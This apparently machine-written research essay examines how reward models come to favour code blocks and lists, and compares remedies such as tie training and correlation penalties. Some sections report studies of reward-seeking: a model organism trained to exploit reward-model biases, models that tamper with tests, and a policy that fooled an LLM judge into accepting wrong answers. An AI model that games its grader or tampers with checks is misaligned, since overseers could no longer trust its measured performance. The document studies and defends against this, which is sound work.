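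The lower doses are more informative because the reward model can learn only about content from most of their pairs. Conflict pairs show whether it follows content or formatting when the two favor different answers. Prompts of a new kind show how widely it applies the formatting cue. All the training questions ask for facts or calculations, so none of the data indicates that a letter of condolence should have a code block. If the letters get code blocks anyway, the model has extended the rule beyond its training data.

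The experiment can't show how often real preference data contain such a cue, or which training stage produced an existing chat model's habits. The results may not apply to much larger models. Code fences around ordinary prose are unusual, and a reward model may score them differently from fences around a command or a table of numbers.

### Habit, or pursuit of the grader's approval?

A policy could put code blocks everywhere out of habit, without any representation of how its answers are scored, or it could have learned that a grader rewards code blocks and write them for that reason. The two would look the same as long as the grader rewards code blocks.

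The simplest way to find out whether a policy uses code blocks out of habit or to get the grader's approval is to tell it that the grader dislikes markdown. A policy with a habit should keep using code blocks, while one that pursues approval should stop. But a policy that just wants to help the user might also stop, because it takes the statement as an instruction. Some prompts should therefore attribute the same dislike to someone with no role in the conversation, such as an academic reviewer. If the policy responds equally to both, its behavior is not specific to graders.

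Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a model built to exploit reward models. Anthropic had created the original model for an exercise in which teams tried to discover its hidden objective. To replicate it, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used DPO to make the model exploit these biases, but left five out of the DPO data.

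DPO made the model exploit both the biases it had practiced and the five held-out ones. Habit alone doesn't explain the held-out result, since learning to add chocolate to recipes gives a model no reason to act on a bias it has only read about. When the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers instead, it exploited the practiced biases more than before and the held-out ones less. They suggest that their filter may have missed examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the answer didn't exploit it. Imitation would teach the model to copy these answers, whereas DPO learns only from the difference between two answers.

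The result shows that training can produce a model that pursues a grader's known preferences, but not that rewarding code blocks would produce one. This model was trained on documents about the biases, and the researchers generated many of its DPO answers with instructions to maximize the reward model's score. A preference dataset with too many code blocks includes neither documents like these nor answers generated this way.

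The researchers also gave the model news articles, one of which revealed a new reward-model preference, such as one for bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article. The model followed new preferences only slightly more often when the article attributed them to a reward model than when it attributed them to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original version, based on Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Even a model built to please reward models may barely react to a statement in its prompt about what they prefer, so a policy that keeps using code blocks after such a statement could still be pursuing approval.

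### Changing what the model believes about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give two reasons not to rely on the prompt. A model may not believe an implausible claim about its grader, or it may recognize the test and do what it thinks the testers want. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they accept that prompts can sometimes reveal reward-seeking but consider them unreliable for measuring it.

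They instead fine-tune the model on synthetic articles, memos and other documents that treat the claim as true. They train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature and the user or developer prefers its opposite, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The features are matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

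The opposing preferences are necessary because a model can assume that one party wants what another does. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it.

For markdown, one copy would learn that the grader dislikes markdown and users like it, and the other would learn the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

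$$\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader likes, users dislike})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader dislikes, users like})$$

where $R$ is the format rate and $\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. Using log-odds matters for a policy that formats nearly everything. Format rates of 97% and 90% differ by only 7 points, but the odds differ by a factor of 3.6.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. For one style feature, the two copies differed by an average of 86 percentage points with this version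 and 33 with the unmodified model.

Given the 33 points for the unmodified model, a positive result for a formatting-trained policy would have to be larger than the result for the same policy before training, or for a policy trained with the plain set. A difference near zero would suggest a habit, but only if the policy had learned and used the new beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post, reports that models could often state a grader's preferences when asked but didn't recall them during a task. Fine-tuning could also make a model copy the style of the documents, a particular risk when the feature is markdown, so both copies should train on documents with the same amount of markup.

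### Why test tampering is a poor guide to formatting

Models that learn to tamper with tests can learn to cheat elsewhere too. After training on *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a different set of programming tasks, up from 3%. A formatting shortcut differs from test tampering in important ways, so it may not have similar effects.

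A model that replaces a checking program avoids the task, while a model that adds a code block leaves the content of its answer unchanged. Tampering with the checking program is wrong on every *Countdown-Code* puzzle, and comparing the files reveals it. A code block is the right choice on some prompts, so detecting one doesn't show that anything is wrong. Khalifa and colleagues say their claims don't cover reward models that score natural language.

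Tampering can also involve disobedience. In some of the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the prompt described the cheats and prohibited them, but training rewarded the model for using them. A model that learns to cheat under these conditions may also learn that it can ignore instructions. In ordinary preference training, nobody tells the policy to avoid code blocks, so rewarding them doesn't teach it to disobey.

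Even with tampering, the wider effects are inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat on programming tasks start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Their models usually learned to cheat, but misbehavior elsewhere varied with the model and the test.

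## What makes training less sensitive to formatting?

The simplest remedy is to delete every preference pair that contains the formatting. Zhang and colleagues tried this on pairs from UltraFeedback, and removing those in which an answer had bold text or a list eliminated 57% of the data. The table compares a reward model trained on the remaining pairs with one trained on all of them, and with a two-score model explained later. The bold and list columns show how often the formatted version won in matched pairs. The other columns show accuracy on four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models pick the better of two answers.

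| Reward model | Bold | List | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores with a correlation penalty | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The researchers left out RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, because a format bias could have affected those results.

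Deletion removed the bias but lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. But they didn't train a reward model on a random 43% of the pairs for comparison, so the kind of data they deleted may also matter. Answers with lists often describe procedures or compare options, and a reward model that never sees such answers has less chance to learn what makes them good.

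Deletion also can't correct a preference for formatting that the reward model inherits from its base model.

### Adding pairs in which the formatted answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples that counted against the cue. They took pairs from the Skywork dataset in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct for, such as a list. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original preferred answer as the winner. They then mixed these counterfactual pairs with ordinary examples from Arena, to keep the new data from differing too much from normal text, and fine-tuned existing reward models on the mixture.

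Averaged over five features, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increase for lists to overcorrection, since before the fine-tuning the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did. With 100 test pairs, the 4.7-point increase is about five more disagreements per reward model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the explanation fits the method, which trains a reward model to penalize a feature whether or not people like it.

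In the simple theory of format weights, the effect of counterfactual pairs depends on how many are added. Structure had a weight of 0.64 in the Skywork sample. For every 1,000 Skywork pairs in which only one answer was structured, adding 310 counterfactual pairs would make structured answers win and lose equally often, bringing the weight to zero. Adding 1,000 instead would bring it to −0.72, a stronger bias against structure than the original bias in its favor.

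### Why ties shrink the format weight

Tie training, proposed by Moya and colleagues, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. For example, both answers might be that February 1900 had 28 days, with one in plain text and the other in a code block. A coin toss decides which answer is labeled "preferred". The ties then go into the training set as ordinary pairs, and the DPO loss stays the same.

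It may seem that random labels would cancel out and teach the model nothing. They do cancel if the format weight is zero. But suppose it is 2, with $\beta=1$. When the coin favors the code block, the model already agrees with the label, so the update raises the format weight by only $1-\sigma(2)\approx0.12$ times the learning rate. When the coin favors plain text, the model is confidently wrong, and the update lowers the weight by $1-\sigma(-2)\approx0.88$ times the learning rate. The average change is a decrease of 0.38. In general, the average update from a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to

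$$\tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\tfrac m2\right)$$

and reduces the margin until it reaches zero. Ties therefore can't push the format weight below zero, as too many counterfactual pairs can.

The two answers in a tie have the same content, so the tie doesn't change the content weight directly. It does change it indirectly, because the content weight grows to explain the labels that formatting no longer explains. The earlier worked example, in which content matches 80% of the labels, shows by how much. If ties make up 30% of all training pairs, the linearized theory gives these results:

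| Ordinary pairs with the cue | Format weight | Content weight | Probability that the better plain answer wins a conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 → 1.20 | 0 → 0.48 | 0.12 → 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.56 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.97 | 0.30 → 0.55 |
| 1% | 1.28 → 0.03 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

A model given only content would have a content weight of 1.2, and adding ties moves the weight toward that value. When the formatting cue is rare, ties almost eliminate its effect. When every ordinary pair has the cue, ties would have to slightly outnumber ordinary pairs for the model to favor the better plain answer.

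Ties matter even more with the exact loss. Without them, the format weight in the 50% case would keep growing for as long as training continued. With 30% ties, the format weight settles at about 1.0 and the content weight at about 1.2.

### What tie training did in experiments

Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the influence of spurious features when margins are small and a further regularity condition holds. Their linear models behaved as predicted, and adding ties also moved the content weights toward those of a model trained without spurious features, eventually closing about 80% of the gap. In their small neural network, making 25% of the pairs ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the spurious correlation was reversed.

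The researchers used their hotel task for the language-model test. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. One hotel had the most attractive values for the irrelevant attributes, such as a large lobby, and the other had the least attractive values. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose the better hotel after DPO.

| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
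|---|---|---|
| Predict quality, as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Predict the opposite | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Ties improved accuracy in both changed conditions without lowering it on pairs like those in training. Surprisingly, the model with ties did better when the attributes were misleading than when they were random. This may be because hotels of similar quality also have similar lobbies in the misleading condition, so a small remaining weight on lobby size rarely changes the choice. In the random condition, two hotels of similar quality can have very different lobbies.

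The paper doesn't make clear how many ties the model needed. It sets the mixing parameter to 0.3, which by its definition means 30% ordinary pairs and 70% ties. But it mentions this setting while recommending a moderate number of ties, so the researchers may have meant 30% ties.

### Choosing the ties that teach the most

A tie changes nothing in training if the model already gives both answers the same score, because the margin is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs and use it to calculate the margin of every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign, and train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

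Another method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the cue. It takes more computation because it requires gradients and information about the curvature of the loss. Under a simplifying assumption about how the ties vary, the researchers prove that ranking by margin is the best rule that uses only the margins. In the experiments, ranking by margin did about as well as the gradient-based method, or better.

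In one experiment, researchers inserted between zero and eight small blue diamond emojis into each answer in pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and it had more diamonds in about 97.5% of the training pairs. The researchers also made ties by pairing a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus some ties, and tested it on pairs in which the safe answer usually had fewer diamonds.

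With 500 selected ties, the model preferred the safe answer in 68.4% of the test pairs, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. Even 750 random ties did worse than 500 selected ones. On a version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. The advantage shrinks as the number selected approaches the number available, because both methods then use almost the same ties.

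A reversed cue is an imperfect test because a model that had learned to score diamonds lower would also do well on it, so the researchers also tested models on pairs in which the spurious features were unrelated to quality. In their linear models, 100 selected ties raised accuracy on this test from 71.0% to 80.2%, so the gain didn't come from reversing the shortcut.

Using all the ties slightly reduced accuracy on pairs like those in training, from 86.0% to 84.2% in the linear models and from 83.7% to 82.8% in the neural networks. Some loss is natural, because the cue helped predict the winner in those pairs.

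### How can anyone know that two answers are equally good?

In the emoji task, removing the diamonds restores the original text exactly, but few real cues can be removed so cleanly. Both papers by Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties at scale.

Ties can help even when the answers aren't exactly equal in content. In a linear experiment by Moya and colleagues, ties with small random differences in content still reduced the spurious weights and improved the content weights. The differences in content have to be small compared with those in the cue. In this experiment they were also random and unrelated to the cue, which may be less true of real errors.

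If developers ask annotators who like code blocks to mark ties, the annotators will consider two answers equal when the one without a code block has slightly better content. The tie loss on such a pair is lowest when the weight the model gives to formatting offsets the difference in content, so the model learns the same bias that the annotators have.

Developers can avoid this by making ties themselves. Removing the code fences from an answer doesn't change its words, so the content stays the same. Adding or removing lists requires a language model to rewrite the text, which has the side effects that RATE is meant to cancel. Developers also need to know which cue to vary. If they suspect several, Moya and colleagues suggest varying each while preserving the content. If they suspect none in particular, the paper suggests building tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts, which could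 vary many features at once.

Selecting ties by margin makes mistakes in the collection more serious. A reward model can give two supposedly equal answers very different scores because it relies on a shortcut or because one answer really is better. If removing a code block made a terminal command hard to copy, a good reward model would score the plain version much lower, and the selection rule would pick that pair for training. Someone should read the selected ties before training.

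### A separate score for formatting

The two-score model in the first table keeps all the data and changes the reward model. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method for length bias. The model has two outputs, $r^A$ for quality and $r^D$ for formatting, and their sum has to predict the preference labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. By itself, this would leave the model free to divide the score in any way. An extra term in the loss prevents that:

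$$\big|\rho(r^A,n)\big|-\rho(r^D,n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing the first part makes the quality score uncorrelated with formatting, while minimizing the second makes the formatting score follow $n$ closely. After training, developers discard the formatting score and use the quality score as the reward.

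The paper's description of this last step is probably wrong. It states that the evaluation uses only $r^D$, the output trained to follow formatting. With that output as the reward, the formatted version should win nearly every matched pair. The reported win rates of 50.5% for bold text and 53.0% for lists make sense only if the researchers used $r^A$.

Bold text is hard to correct for because it appears in fewer than 2% of the answers. Many batches contain none, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for bold text without addressing this, accuracy on the chat part of RewardBench fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping pairs by whether they contained bold text, and skipping the penalty in batches without any, brought it back to 98.0%. Other rare cues, such as code blocks in ordinary conversation, might need the same treatment.

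With both corrections, the model lost at most 1.1 points on any part of RewardBench and gained 4.6 on reasoning, which is clearly better than deletion. But a zero correlation with formatting doesn't prove that the score ignores it, since a model could reward a few bold words and penalize many. The penalty also applies regardless of why formatting and quality go together. If answers with lists have better content on average, the quality score can reach zero correlation only by undervaluing that content or penalizing the lists.

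The main experiments used the corrected reward model to rank existing chat models, and most Llama-based models fell while the GPT-4 and Claude models rose. They didn't train a policy on the corrected scores, so they don't show how the correction changes how often a policy uses formatting. That matters more than the rankings, because a small remaining bonus for formatting can have a large effect in reinforcement learning.

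### Changing what the grader reads

Developers can also remove the markup from each answer before scoring it, without changing the reward model. A program deletes the asterisks, heading marks and code fences, so the plain and formatted versions of the answer about February become identical and get the same score. This guarantees that adding fences doesn't raise the score, which training on ties cannot do.

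Developers should also train the reward model on text without markup, or the text it scores will differ from its training data. Some traces of formatting remain, because a list without bullets is still a series of short, parallel phrases. A more serious problem is that the policy gets no reward for using formatting well. It could put a terminal command in the middle of a paragraph, or omit a requested table, without losing reward. Developers would need a separate check for such requests, and a program that grades code should still receive the code fences.

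For questions with known answers, a judge that compares the policy's answer with a reference can still make mistakes. *When the Judge Gets Played* describes a case in which GPT-4o had the reference answers and still accepted many wrong answers. A simple search for the reference in each answer revealed the problem.

A model could also exploit such a search if it were used as the reward, since an answer that mentions both 28 and 29 days contains the right number. The search works better as a warning. Su reports that on SimpleQA, 85% of the accepted answers from the model that had learned to fool the judge didn't contain the reference, compared with between 12% and 33% for three other models. The judge accepted only six to eight answers from each of those three, so their figures are rough, but the gap is large enough to justify stopping a training run and reading some answers.

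A developer could also have the policy end with a short final answer and show the judge only that. The judge would then see a wrong answer such as "29 days" without headings or invented context. This works for facts and calculations but not for essays or advice.

Su's team has seen no reward hacking since it shortened the judge's prompt, but this was not a controlled comparison. At the same time, the team changed the maximum length of the judge's reply and lowered the temperature, which controls how random the reply is, from 0.5 to 0.

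The change in temperature is probably not the reason, since the old judge made nearly the same mistakes each time it graded the same answers. The researchers could easily test the new prompt by giving the new judge the old answers that GPT-4o wrongly accepted and counting how many it accepts. If it accepted most of them, the shorter prompt would not explain why the problem disappeared.

### When the reader needs the code block

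Zhang and colleagues want their remedy to produce a win rate of 50% in matched pairs, while Bharadwaj and colleagues want theirs to produce agreement with people. These goals conflict for lists. A reward model that chose between prose and a list at random would meet the first goal but disagree with people on half of the pairs, far more than the 12.6% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured before any correction.

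In reinforcement learning, overcorrecting a formatting bias can be as damaging as the original bias. Suppose a reference model uses a code block in 90% of its answers to programming questions, and a corrected reward model subtracts 0.5 for every block. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds formula for a constant bonus predicts that the rate will fall to about 6%. If a test program ran only code in blocks, nearly every solution would then fail.

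A developer can use ties to limit the correction to certain prompts, for example by making them from calendar questions and letters of condolence but not from programming questions. For terminal commands, the developer adds ordinary pairs in which the version with a code block is preferred. A model with one format weight for all prompts couldn't fit both kinds of pair, but a language model could learn the difference because it reads the prompt. It can't learn this from data with the formatting deleted, because the useful code blocks are gone too. The correlation penalty could in principle apply only to prompts where formatting is useless, but Zhang and colleagues applied it to all prompts.

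Many prompts fall between these extremes, such as a student's request for a summary. For those, developers can ask people to compare the two versions and keep the proportions of their votes. If 70% prefer the list, the list gets the label "preferred" in 70% of the copies of that pair. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the list adds

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx0.85$$

to the score. A tie with random labels is the special case in which the votes are even and the bonus is zero.

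The policy could still overuse lists. With $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a list by nearly 5,000, so the policy would write one almost every time. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this effect but would also limit improvements in content. To also satisfy the 30% who prefer prose, the reward model would have to learn to predict from the prompt whether the reader wants a list, and many prompts don't contain that information.
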